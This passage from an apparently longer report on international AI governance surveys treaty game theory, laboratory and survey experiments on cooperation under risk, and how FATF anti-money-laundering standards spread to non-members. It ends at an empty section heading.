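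Offering payment also gives states a reason to hold out for money. Of the nine poorer states in the example, four could profit from restraining together without payment, so the rich state need only pay the other five. But none of the four has a reason to admit this while its neighbours are collecting 2.5. Harstad describes a related problem, in which countries that have invested little in clean technology find emission limits expensive and bargain for easier terms. Other countries expect this and invest less themselves, which can leave everyone worse off than without negotiations. A government might similarly delay founding an AI testing office until someone offers to pay for it.

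Countries can struggle to divide the gains from cooperation, even when those gains are large. Nordhaus imagines three regions that gain 300 from cooperating and decide by majority vote how to share it. An equal split gives each region 100. Two of them can then agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, but a new majority can overturn that deal, and any later one, just as easily. Nordhaus therefore leaves side payments out of his climate club, though he suggests that the poorest countries might be excused from its obligations.

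### Exclusive benefits and tipping points

In the ten-state example, a state that joins a treaty of four or more loses 2.5, since it gives up 3.5 and gets back 1. A members-only benefit worth more than 2.5 makes joining worthwhile. With a benefit of 3, each member of a full treaty gets 9.5 and would get only 9 by leaving. A penalty of 3 on outsiders works equally well, since a member would then get 6.5 by staying and 6 by leaving.

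Economists call a group that shares the cost of such a benefit a club. Nordhaus gives four conditions for a successful club: it has something to share, every member gains after paying its dues, no member wants to leave, and members can exclude or penalise outsiders at low cost to themselves. The last condition may be hard to meet for AI.

A benefit that is worth 3 however many states belong would persuade even the first state to sign, but the force of trade penalties depends on how many countries impose them. Suppose each member's refusal to trade lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.4. If six states have joined, an outsider loses 2.4 in trade and gains 2.5 by not restraining its developers, so it stays out. Seven members is the tipping point, because an outsider then loses 2.8, which is more than the 2.5 it gains, so it joins and the remaining states follow. Both a full treaty and a treaty of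 four are stable, and which one comes about depends on what governments expect each other to do.

Barrett (1997) found in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* that a credible threat of sanctions may sustain full cooperation if the treaty also has a minimum participation clause. In the example, the treaty might take effect only once eight states had ratified it, so that no government risked joining a group too small to hold together. If this works, every state joins and none restricts trade. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) are more guarded in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*. In their theory, linking trade to a global public good produces, at best, a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what the others are doing.

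The threat of a trade penalty also has to be believable, which is difficult because a country that bans imports from an outsider hurts its own consumers and manufacturers. Barrett argues that the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions were credible mainly because of leakage. When members stopped making a harmful chemical, production could move to non-members, and a trade ban stopped members from losing that business. If AI developers moved to countries with looser rules, members would likewise have a commercial reason to carry out a threat to ban those developers' products.

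Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, observes that harsher penalties deter more but are less credible. They also raise the question of who may decide what a country owes the rest of the world. Countries outside the treaty may retaliate and start a trade war if they consider it unfair. Barrett therefore thinks penalties often need to come with payments, so that a poor country isn't punished for not doing something it could not afford. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, simulated an embargo in a world with two types of country. In some cases the embargo stabilised a global agreement that would otherwise have failed. In others it was unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive, depending partly on how much the two types differed.

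### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of 15 world regions, using estimates for the real economy. Members of the climate club agree to a minimum price on carbon emissions and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He searched for a coalition that no region or group of regions would gain by joining or leaving.

Without a tariff, no region joins. When Nordhaus started the simulation with the industrial countries that had accepted binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, the coalition always fell apart. Small tariffs made a large difference:

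- With a carbon price of $12.50 or $25 a tonne, every region joins once the tariff reaches about 2 per cent.
- At $50 a tonne, a tariff of 5 per cent or more secures over 90 per cent of the possible gain.
- At $100 a tonne, some regions stay out even when the tariff is 10 per cent.

The highest target carbon price fails because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the price, while the cost of staying outside the club does not. Most countries would rather accept the penalty than join, and the small club that remains cannot impose much of one. With mid-range tariffs, a $100 target produces a lower average carbon price than a $50 target. By the same logic, a penalty large enough to get states to adopt AI testing rules might be far too small to make them give up frontier training.

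These results depend heavily on how tariffs work in the model. In one example, the United States is deciding whether to join a club of the other high-income countries with a carbon price of $25. Joining would cost it $8.2 billion a year without tariffs, but would leave it $44.1 billion better off with a 4 per cent tariff. Most of the difference is the $36.7 billion it gains by taxing imports from the remaining outsiders, and the rest is the $15.6 billion loss it avoids by joining. The gain from taxing imports would shrink as more countries joined.

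Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders never retaliate, because new trade rules would forbid it. The penalty therefore costs members nothing and even makes them money. By contrast, a ban on selling AI chips to outsiders would cost the sellers customers. Nordhaus presents the club as an extended example rather than a treaty proposal, and warns that it could endanger the world trading system.

### Why states break their promises

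The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that governments generally intend to keep their treaties. When they fail to, it is often because the rules are unclear or because they lack the money, staff or administrative control to comply. Chayes and Chayes therefore preferred clarifying the rules and helping governments follow them to imposing formal sanctions, which they described, in a passage Barrett quotes, as "rarely used when granted, and likely to be ineffective when used".

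The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in 1996 that good compliance may prove very little. They argued that states keep most of their treaties because they avoid signing ones that would require them to change much, and that deeper commitments would need enforcement because states would be tempted to cheat.

Climate treaties give Downs and colleagues some support. Barrett notes that countries complied perfectly with the United Nations climate convention of 1992, and that it did not require anyone to cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol did require cuts, and in 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30 per cent above its target, although Canada is a rich country with a capable civil service and its target was a single number. Canada withdrew in 2011. The penalty for missing a target was a larger cut in the next period, but a country could bargain for a looser limit in that period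 or refuse to take part.

Barrett contrasts this with a dispute over steel. In 2002 the United States imposed steel tariffs that broke World Trade Organization rules. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, an important state in the coming presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. Enforcement was easier here because trade takes place between pairs of countries, so the injured party can retaliate against the offender alone, whereas a country that cuts back its own climate efforts in protest harms everyone.

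Barrett tried to settle the argument by assuming that Chayes and Chayes were right and that every state keeps its word. Cooperation among many states still failed under this assumption, because states could decline to join a treaty. Barrett adds that a treaty able to stop members from leaving can also stop them from cheating without further measures, since the worst a cheating member can do is behave as if it had left.

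Harstad considers compliance arguably the harder problem. Other states can respond at once if a member leaves openly, but if it cheats, they keep restraining themselves until they find out. The less likely they are to detect a breach, the less the treaty can demand before cheating becomes worthwhile. Harstad's account fits secret AI training better than Barrett's does.

Both sides of the dispute could be right about different states. Training officials would help a government that lacks the staff to test AI models. But a government secretly running a forbidden project already has plenty of expertise, and more training would only make it better at the project.

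### Where AI strains the theory

In these models, the reward for joining is harmless, since cheaper imports do not warm the planet much. But AI chips and AI models might add to the danger that the treaty is meant to reduce. Suppose each of the ten states receives AI technology worth 4 for joining, and each delivery makes all ten states less safe by 1.1. A state that joins gains 4 − 1.1 = 2.9 from its delivery, which is more than the 2.5 it loses by restraining its developers. So all ten join, and each ends up with 6.5 + 4 − 11 = −0.5, which is worse than having no treaty. Recipients will not object, because each gets the whole reward from its own delivery but suffers only a tenth of the harm, so the supplier has to choose rewards that add little danger.

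A reward also needs to be exclusive. If members receive technology worth 3 but outsiders can buy something worth 1 from another supplier, membership offers an advantage of only 2, and states leave. Models with downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek-R1, are hard to withhold from anyone. Each rival supplier may also benefit from dropping its conditions to win customers, even if all of them would prefer to keep the conditions. Suppliers might therefore need to agree among themselves before they could use access to bring others into an agreement.

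The ten-state example treats safety as a sum to which each state adds 1. Cuts in carbon emissions add up roughly this way, but a single reckless developer might cause an AI catastrophe however careful the rest were. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because the smallest contribution sets the level of protection for everyone. States then have less reason to free ride, since a state that defects loses its own protection too. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* finds that equal states need no treaty in this case, while unequal states do need one and cannot sustain it without transfers. With transfers, even a coalition of all states can be stable, though usually when the gains from cooperating are low. A holdout would be in a strong position to demand a large payment, because the other states could not make up for its absence.

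States are also far from equal in AI. If most of the danger comes from American and Chinese companies, a treaty between those two countries could remove most of it. In Nordhaus's simplest model of climate treaties, countries of different sizes pair off with the one closest in size, so the largest joins the second largest. Barrett's objection to relying on threats applies only when there are three or more players, so two governments that can observe each other may be able to sustain restraint by reciprocity alone, though bringing in other states would be a separate task.

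Penalties are hardest to use against the United States and China, the states whose participation matters most, because both could retaliate against most of the countries that tried to punish them. If the two acted together, they could make it very expensive for other countries to stay outside an agreement, but those countries might reasonably object that they had no part in writing the rules.

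## Laboratory experiments on danger, uncertainty and trade penalties

The theory of treaties assumes that governments work out what serves their interests and expect other governments to do the same. Nobody can rerun a real negotiation to test this, but experimenters can give people money and have them play the games that the theory describes. Most of these experiments imitate climate negotiations, and the players are usually students.

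### Six players and a target of €120

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced a game that many later experiments adapt. Six players start with €40 each, and in each of ten rounds a player pays €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120 by the end, everyone keeps whatever they haven't paid in. If it falls short, they risk losing all their remaining money. The chance of loss was 90 per cent for some groups, 50 per cent for others and 10 per cent for the rest.

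Players who split the target evenly each pay €20 and keep €20. Players in a group that pays nothing each keep €40 if they avoid the loss. On average, they keep €4 when the chance of loss is 90 per cent, €20 when it is 50 per cent and €36 when it is 10 per cent, so paying is clearly better than gambling only at 90 per cent. About half of the groups at that level reached the target, according to a summary in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*. Groups at the lower levels generally failed.

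The failures at 90 per cent matter most for AI. These players all knew how great the danger was, and cooperating was worth five times as much as doing nothing. But paying is worthwhile only if the others pay too. A player who puts in €20 and sees the fund fall just short can expect to keep €2, compared with €4 for a player who never pays. Half of the groups failed to overcome this trust dilemma, even though their members agreed about the danger.

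### Uncertainty about where the danger begins

Milinski and colleagues' players knew how much they had to pay to be safe. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) studied what happens when players do not know this amount. Earlier research, including their own 2012 experiment, had found that cooperation collapsed when players were uncertain where the threshold was, but that uncertainty about the damage from crossing it had no effect on cooperation.

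In the 2014 experiment, groups of ten contributed poker chips. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip contributed earned each player €0.05, but if the group's total fell below a threshold, each player lost €15. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only a range centred on 150, and a computerised wheel picked the threshold after they had contributed.

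Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 and each player plans to give 15 chips. A player who withholds one chip saves €1, but the group then misses the threshold and the player loses €15. Players therefore have no reason to withhold chips as long as they expect the others to contribute.

Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere between 140 and 160, and the group plans to contribute 160 to be safe. Withholding one chip raises the chance of disaster by only one in twenty. On average, this costs the player a twentieth of €15, or €0.75, plus the €0.05 that the chip would have earned. The chip costs €1, so the player does better by keeping the money. The other nine players lose €0.80 each, but the player who cheats does not bear that loss. If everyone reasons this way, nobody buys the expensive chips. The cheap ones add up to only 100, too few to prevent the disaster, so nobody has a reason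 to buy those either.

With a range of 145 to 155, each missing chip raises the chance of disaster by one in ten and costs the player €1.55, so contributing is worthwhile again. In general, full cooperation can hold only if

width of the range ≤ X / (c − b)

where X is each player's loss in a disaster, c is the price of an expensive chip and b is what it earns the buyer. Here the limit is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

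Uncertainty about the damage has no such effect. If the threshold is 150 but the loss could be anything from €5 to €25, a player who withholds the last chip needed saves €1 but still loses €15 on average.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested five ranges on 500 students, with ten groups per range. In the table below, the second column follows from the experiment's payoffs, and the last two columns give the results.

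| Threshold (chips) | Average benefit to the buyer of the last €1 chip | Groups that avoided disaster | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 for certain, the rest with a chance of at least 30% | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | none | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | none | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | none | 18% |

The difference between the first two rows could be chance, but both differ clearly from the other three. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 saved no group, while narrowing it further to 10 saved several. Partly locating a threshold may therefore achieve little until the range is narrow enough. Still, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews later experiments, reports that people cooperate more when a threshold is uncertain than when there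 is no threshold.

Governments could agree that sufficiently powerful AI would be catastrophic and still face the same problem. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, but nobody has shown that the danger begins there. If it might begin anywhere across a wide range, each slightly larger model adds only a little risk, which all states share, while the state that builds the model gets most of the benefit.

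Barrett and Dannenberg's players were all equally uncertain, but governments may disagree, which could be worse. Suppose one government thinks the danger starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and another thinks it starts at 10²⁸. The second sees no safety benefit in a limit of 10²⁶, however terrible it thinks a disaster would be. It would need another reason to accept that limit, such as a payment, a penalty or a promise of restraint on something it does fear.

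A larger potential loss also makes cooperation possible across a wider range. If each player had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the formula would have allowed a range of 158 chips, wider than any in the experiment. A government that expected human extinction might therefore hold back even if it had only a vague idea of where the danger began. Barrett and Dannenberg varied only the range, so they did not test how real players would respond to a much larger loss.

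### Pledges and inequality

Barrett and Dannenberg's players could all announce how much they intended to contribute, but their pledges became less reliable as the range widened. Pledges seem to help people who want to cooperate find a common plan, but they seem to help much less when each player gains by breaking a pledge.

*Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) tested pledges in Milinski and colleagues' game, with a known target and a 50 per cent chance of loss. The 240 students played in groups of six. A computer chose the payments for the first three rounds. In equal groups, everyone paid €2 a round. In unequal groups, three players paid €4 a round and the other three paid nothing, which left "poor" players with €28 and "rich" ones with €40. Half of the groups could twice make non-binding pledges about what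 they would pay.

| Groups that reached the target | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

These rates are rough because there were so few groups, and even the rise from two to six was only weakly significant. But the payoffs explain why inequality would make the target harder to reach. If everyone paid €2 a round from then on, a rich player would finish with €26, compared with an average of €20 from paying nothing and gambling. A poor player would average €14 either way. Poor players therefore gained from reaching the target only if the rich paid more than the poor did.

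In unequal groups that succeeded, the rich paid an average of €3.17 in the first round they controlled, compared with €2.06 in those that failed. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the poor but only 62 per cent of the rich agreed that the rich should pay more. Tavoni and colleagues conclude that the poor will not make up for inaction by the rich. However, *When Fairness Is Not Enough* found that poor players contributed disproportionately in the same type of game.

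A freeze on AI development would resemble the equal payments in this game, because states that had already built powerful models would keep their gains. The results suggest that the leading AI states would recruit others more easily if they visibly accepted larger sacrifices early on.

*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also found that communication helped, even in culturally mixed groups. It encouraged cooperative players to keep cooperating but did not change committed free riders. The experimenters suggest that climate negotiators might achieve more by building on existing goodwill than by persuading sceptics. That advice suits a game in which generous players can cover a shortfall, but not a race between two states, where neither can make up for the other's refusal to slow down.

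### Voting for trade penalties

When a threshold is very uncertain, fear of crossing it does not deter players. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that countries in that situation need ways to enforce cooperation, such as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. In *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements* (2022), they examined whether people would choose such a penalty and whether it would work.

In the 2019 version of Barrett and Dannenberg's study, groups of five play 25 rounds. A player can keep 5 tokens or contribute them, which gives all five players 2 tokens each. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which keeping the tokens always leaves a player 3 tokens better off. Players also earn tokens by trading with one another, 3 per partner in half of the groups and 1 per partner in the rest.

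Trade continues regardless of who contributes unless it is linked to contributions. With the link, contributors and non-contributors stop trading with each other, so the penalty hurts both sides. When trade is worth 3 tokens, a player does better by contributing if at least three of the other four players contribute; when it is worth 1 token, only if all four do. The students handed in red or black cards, and their instructions never mentioned trade or public goods.

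Groups played five rounds without a link, then voted four times on whether to adopt one, playing five rounds after each vote. Under a unilateral rule, one vote was enough to impose the link on everyone, and nobody had to contribute. Under a treaty rule, the link needed three votes to take effect, or four when trade was worth little, and those who voted for it then had to contribute. Twenty groups played each version.

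| Value of trade | Voting rule | Groups that linked, first vote | Groups that linked, last vote | Contributions after last vote, linked groups | Contributions after last vote, unlinked groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Unilateral | 80% | 80% | 94% | 17% |
| High | Treaty | 50% | 95% | 99% | 36% |
| Low | Unilateral | 100% | 75% | 72% | 18% |
| Low | Treaty | 40% | 75% | 100% | 25% |

Groups that voted for a link may already have been more cooperative, so the last two columns probably exaggerate the link's effect. Across linked and unlinked groups combined, contributions after the last vote were about 79 and 96 per cent in the two high-trade versions, and 59 and 81 per cent in the low-trade ones. Before any vote, they ranged from 40 to 46 per cent.

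The treaty rule won support more slowly but was much safer. Under the unilateral rule, groups that linked and failed to coordinate either failed again or abandoned the link in 15 of 18 cases. The obligation to contribute seems to have mattered more than the size of the majority, because a version that required a majority but left everyone free to defect did no better than the unilateral rule.

The treaty rule works like Barrett's minimum participation clause, but under the game's rules members could not break their promise, whereas governments could still cheat. The players could also hurt one another equally by cutting off trade, unlike countries such as Kenya and the United States.

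### From students to governments

These games were played for around €20, so their success rates are a poor guide to how often governments would cooperate. They are more useful for testing whether people respond to incentives as the theory predicts. The best evidence that they do is the abrupt failure of cooperation when the range of possible thresholds widened from 145–155 to 140–160, because Barrett and Dannenberg had calculated in advance where cooperation should break down.

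Governments have expert advisers and deal with one another for decades, so they might cooperate better than anonymous students. But they can hide their actions, and they have no printed table of payoffs that everyone accepts. Tavoni and colleagues warn against extrapolating even to climate policy, where countries face different risks and much of the damage arrives gradually. No player in these games can cause the disaster alone, whereas a single AI developer might be able to.

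*Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) studied a collective-risk game played by elected representatives, whose groups could replace them afterwards. Voters favoured representatives who extorted cooperation, in effect giving little and leaving others to make up the difference. A government might likewise win support at home by making its rivals bear most of the burden of an agreement, even if everyone wants the agreement to succeed.

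*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) deals more directly with AI. Pairs of players represent rival companies and choose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, and whoever takes the most development steps wins. The main finding is that falling behind leads players to develop unsafely, which fits Roussel and colleagues' prediction that the laggard is harder to persuade to pause. But the players are still individuals acting as companies, and they have no treaty to join.

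### What citizens want from an AI agreement

Survey experiments can test real treaty terms on a wider public. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two proposals whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature adds to a proposal's appeal.

Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, surveyed 45,135 adults in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China in 2024. Their hypothetical agreements had 40 to 160 member countries and differed in subject, enforcement and who led the drafting. Respondents most strongly preferred broad membership. They also favoured leadership by the United Nations and some form of enforcement, although enforcement could reduce their own country's freedom of action. None of the proposals offered countries money, expertise or access to AI in return for joining.

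Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. Their preference for international over national rules was about a quarter as strong, though it was stronger for military AI. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, while in the two leading AI states, Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

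## How anti-money-laundering standards spread to non-members

Most of the world's governments have rewritten their laws to satisfy the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an organisation they do not belong to. Laboratory experiments with students cannot show whether governments would do this. FATF has about forty members, but its wider network includes more than 200 jurisdictions and observers (FATF, 2026), and nearly all of these jurisdictions have promised to meet its standards.

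Ho and colleagues cite FATF as a precedent for AI and repeat its secretariat's explanation that states see the standards as in their own interests. Political scientists have suggested other reasons: banks punish the states that FATF criticises, powerful governments coerce weaker ones, or governments copy one another. Anyone who hopes to repeat FATF's success with AI needs to know which explanation is right. Good arguments will achieve little if governments adopted the standards because they feared losing access to foreign banks.

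### From the G7 to two hundred jurisdictions

The G7, a group of large industrial democracies, created FATF in 1989 as a temporary task force against drug money. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) lists its founders as the G7 governments, the European Commission and eight other countries, including Switzerland and Luxembourg. FATF published its Recommendations in 1990. Under the current version, governments should make money laundering and terrorist financing crimes, require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, and set up an office, called a financial intelligence unit, to collect and analyse those reports.

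FATF's members first applied the rules to themselves. Experts from some member states evaluated the laws of others. This peer review brought members' policies close together during the 1990s, according to *Studies in the Political Economy of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation* (Nershi, 2021). The reviews were mostly cooperative, although FATF threatened Austria with expulsion until it gave up one of its financial secrecy laws.

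Towards the end of the decade, FATF and the G7 began offering non-members technical assistance and other material support to adopt the standards, and many of these countries wrote them into national law. Small countries with large financial sectors had more reason to refuse, because they attracted clients partly by offering secrecy.

Nine affiliated regional bodies now cover most of the states outside FATF. A state that joins one commits to FATF's standards and accepts evaluation by the same method as FATF members. These states therefore take part in the FATF system, even if they have little say over its rules. FATF also admitted several large countries that might have built a rival system, including Russia in 2002–03, China in 2006–07 and India in 2009–10.

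The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank gave the standards a wider reach than FATF, a group of rich countries, could have given them alone. In 2002 they agreed with FATF on a common method for evaluating countries, and the IMF carried out some of the evaluations, including Thailand's in 2007. The drawback was that the IMF objected to FATF's most effective tool.

### The blacklist of 2000 to 2006

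In February 2000, FATF published criteria for identifying "non-cooperative countries and territories" and a list of possible countermeasures, from warnings to banks up to full economic sanctions. It reviewed 29 jurisdictions and put 15 of them on a blacklist that June. The next year it reviewed another 18 and added eight.

Governments reacted fast. According to Nershi, four large offshore centres among the first 15 (the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama) quickly met every demand. Seven others, including Israel and Russia, made significant concessions, and three more did enough to avoid sanctions. Only Nauru was too slow, and the United States and other FATF members imposed full sanctions on it.

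The Philippines had until September 2001 to pass an anti-money-laundering law that satisfied FATF. Its congress passed a bill near the deadline, but FATF rejected it before the president could sign it, and the president sent it back for amendment. "I thought the Philippines is a Republic, not a commonwealth," one senator complained. Nershi cites another case from the political scientist Daniel Drezner, in which officials from the United States and several allies went through a blacklisted country's draft law line by line at the US Treasury. The country's representative promised to fix the passages they disliked.

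FATF did not review its own members for this list. According to Nershi, it would have had to blacklist Switzerland and Luxembourg if it had. It also made the Bahamas license all its financial institutions, which no FATF member required at home. A representative of Antigua called FATF the "creation of a handful of rich countries".

IMF board members from developing countries thought blacklisting was unfair and conflicted with the Fund's voluntary, consensual way of working. The IMF agreed to help with evaluations only if FATF stopped blacklisting countries, and FATF accepted. FATF stopped reviewing new countries for the list in 2002 and removed the last remaining country, Myanmar, in 2006.

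### From evaluation to removal

FATF brought public lists back in a more procedural form, and the present system dates largely from 2010. It begins with a mutual evaluation, which each country undergoes roughly once a decade. Lagarda and Verastegui describe the steps:

- At least six months before the visit, FATF's secretariat sets a timetable with the country, which must then show that its laws meet the standards and work in practice.
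- A team of about five experts, including specialists in law, finance and policing, spends around ten working days in the country.
- The team and the government then argue over the draft report for at least 27 weeks.
- FATF's members settle the final wording at a plenary meeting.

A country that does badly usually has a year to fix the problems. If serious problems remain, FATF asks the government for a high-level commitment to an action plan and puts the country on the grey list, which is updated every February, June and October. States that make too little progress or refuse to cooperate can end up on the black list.

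FATF put Côte d'Ivoire, a member of its West African sister body, on the grey list on 25 October 2024 after finding weaknesses in how the country detected and prevented illicit transactions. The government agreed to a plan covering financial supervision, investigations, information sharing and enforcement. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) reports that the country then supervised banks more closely, improved access to information about who owns companies, and carried out more investigations and prosecutions. In June 2026 FATF judged the plan substantially complete. Inspectors then visited to check that the reforms were real and likely to last, and FATF removed the country from the list on 30 October 2026.

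FATF's grey list, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), named 22 jurisdictions in June. In October FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco and added none, which leaves 18. According to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026), the black list consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea but only for extra checks on business with Myanmar. It has warned Vietnam, which is on the grey list, to make tangible improvements by February 2027. According to Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags*, FATF has listed 87 countries over the years, some more than once.

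The grey list is less one-sided than the old blacklist. FATF added South Africa, one of its own members, in 2023 (FATF 2023) and removed it in 2025 after it completed its action plan (FATF 2025). FATF has also begun to invite a few non-members to its meetings as guests. Kenya, which is on the grey list, was among the first.

### Adopting the rules for their own sake

The countries that changed their laws in the late 1990s, before FATF had a blacklist, are the best evidence for the secretariat's explanation. They faced no formal threat, so some of them probably found the rules useful, or at least acceptable when others helped to pay.

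Governments would have a selfish reason to stop money laundering if it harmed their own economies. Nershi found little documentation of such harm at the national level, although many authors say it occurs. Nershi also looked at Switzerland, Panama and Denmark after news broke of major money-laundering investigations there, and found no clear sign that their economies suffered.

A government may pass an anti-money-laundering law because it wants to catch drug traffickers, or because it wants its banks to remain able to do business with banks in New York. Both motives count as self-interest, but only the first gives the government much reason to enforce the law after the inspectors leave.

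### Banks as enforcers

Banks move money between countries through accounts they hold with one another, an arrangement called correspondent banking. Most small economies could hardly trade without it. A large bank in New York or London risks heavy fines at home if criminal money passes through it, and it may earn very little from a partner bank in a small country. If FATF lists that country, the large bank may find it easier to drop the partner than to check every payment.

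Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, uses the term "market enforcement" for what happens when banks and investors restrict the access to capital of a state listed by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), making it expensive for the state to keep ignoring the rules. In a later book, Morse adds that the state's own banks then lobby for new laws. Morse expects market enforcement to work when the organisation that writes the list is a credible judge of policy and the states it monitors compete for capital. In the 2019 study, Morse concludes that FATF's lists significantly increased the number of states that have made terrorist financing a crime.

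Researchers disagree about whether statistical evidence shows that banks punish listed states. Lagarda and Verastegui of the Inter-American Development Bank think banks do, as do Kida and Paetzold, who studied capital flows in a 2021 IMF working paper. *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020) argues that the evidence does not hold up when examined closely. Nershi found mixed results for the older blacklist.

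| Study | Countries and period | Method | Estimated effect of listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morse | 49, of which 10 listed; 2010–2015 | Regression with economic controls | Money owed by banks to foreigners about 14% lower |
| Kida and Paetzold | 89 emerging and developing, of which 78 listed; 2000–2017 | Regression with controls chosen by machine learning | Capital inflows lower by 7.6% of GDP |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance | 135, of which 47 listed; 2010–2015 | Morse's regression without the controls | About 3% lower, not distinguishable from zero |
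| Nershi | 9 blacklisted in 2000–2001; followed to 2014 | Synthetic controls | GDP per person lower in three, little changed in six |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | 86, of which 45 listed; 2000–2024 | Machine learning, plus a test for a sudden drop at listing | Inflows lower by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

#### The missing countries in Morse's sample

Morse's regression controlled for inflation, public debt and several other factors that affect how much foreigners lend. Many countries do not publish all of these figures every quarter, and the regression left out any quarter for which a country's figures were incomplete. This reduced the number of observations from 3,288 to 656, and the number of listed countries from 47 to ten.

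Case-Ruchala and Nance first removed the controls but kept the same 656 observations. The estimate hardly changed, so the controls were not responsible for it. They then ran the regression without controls on every country with banking data, a sample of 2,680 observations that included all 47 listed countries. The effect nearly vanished. Morse's result therefore seems to depend on which countries keep complete statistics.

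In 2024 the pair published a fuller analysis, which covered the years up to 2020 and used a newer method designed for countries being listed at different times. They found no significant effect on bank lending, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. This does not show that the effect is zero. Their 95 per cent confidence interval for quarterly bank liabilities runs from a fall of about 35 per cent to a rise of about 26 per cent, and Morse's estimate is well within it. The simpler regression in the table is more precise and largely rules out an average fall of more than about 6 per cent, but it has no economic controls.

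They also asked people in the industry how banks choose their clients. Banks consult dozens or even hundreds of lists and buy detailed files on individual customers from specialist companies. By comparison, a FATF listing of a customer's country is crude information. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of thirteen global banks, publishes a standard questionnaire of 107 questions for checking other banks. Nine of the questions refer to FATF's standards, but none refer to its lists. This is good evidence about how a bank judges a prospective client, but weaker evidence about a bank that has already decided to leave a country, since that bank has no need to ask these questions.

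#### A sudden drop at the listing date

FATF lists countries because their institutions are weak, and weak institutions deter investors even without a listing. To separate the two effects, Lagarda and Verastegui looked for a sudden fall in inflows in the quarter in which FATF publishes its list. A country's institutions do not suddenly get worse in that quarter, so such a fall is more likely to come from the listing itself. They found that inflows fell by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points of GDP that quarter. They think this happens because many banks sort countries into risk categories in automated compliance systems and update the categories only when the official list appears.

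The main estimates of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent would mean $260 million to $520 million less coming in for an economy that produces $20 billion a quarter. The fall was concentrated in emerging economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. Outflows changed less. When FATF removed a country from the list, only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows returned, probably because banks are slow to reopen accounts they have closed.

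The test would also pick up other problems in the same quarter, such as an election crisis, although their effects should partly cancel out across 45 countries. Part of the banking data is proprietary, which makes the results harder for others to check. If people switched to informal money transfers or cryptocurrency, the figures would overstate what the country lost.

#### Nershi's synthetic countries

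Nershi estimated the effect of blacklisting on a whole economy by comparing each blacklisted country with a weighted average of countries that were never blacklisted. For the Bahamas, the weights were chosen so that the average resembled the country before 2000. Any later difference between the two is the estimated effect.

After the listing, GDP per person was on average 19 per cent lower in the Bahamas than in its twin, 10 per cent lower in Dominica and 4 per cent lower in Israel. Egypt, Guatemala, Hungary, Nigeria, Panama, and St Vincent and the Grenadines stayed close to their twins. The other 14 blacklisted jurisdictions lacked data or had been through some other upheaval.

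Nershi suggests that countries with large service sectors suffered more, since banking is a service, but presents this only as a working hypothesis. The data do not support it strongly. Services made up about 60 per cent of the economy in both Dominica and St Vincent before the listing, but only Dominica fell behind. Panama's share was 68 per cent, yet it showed no loss. Israel's result is hard to interpret because the second intifada and the collapse of technology shares both began in 2000. The Bahamas left the blacklist within about a year, so a fourteen-year loss seems a lot to attribute to the listing.

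### Why the results differ

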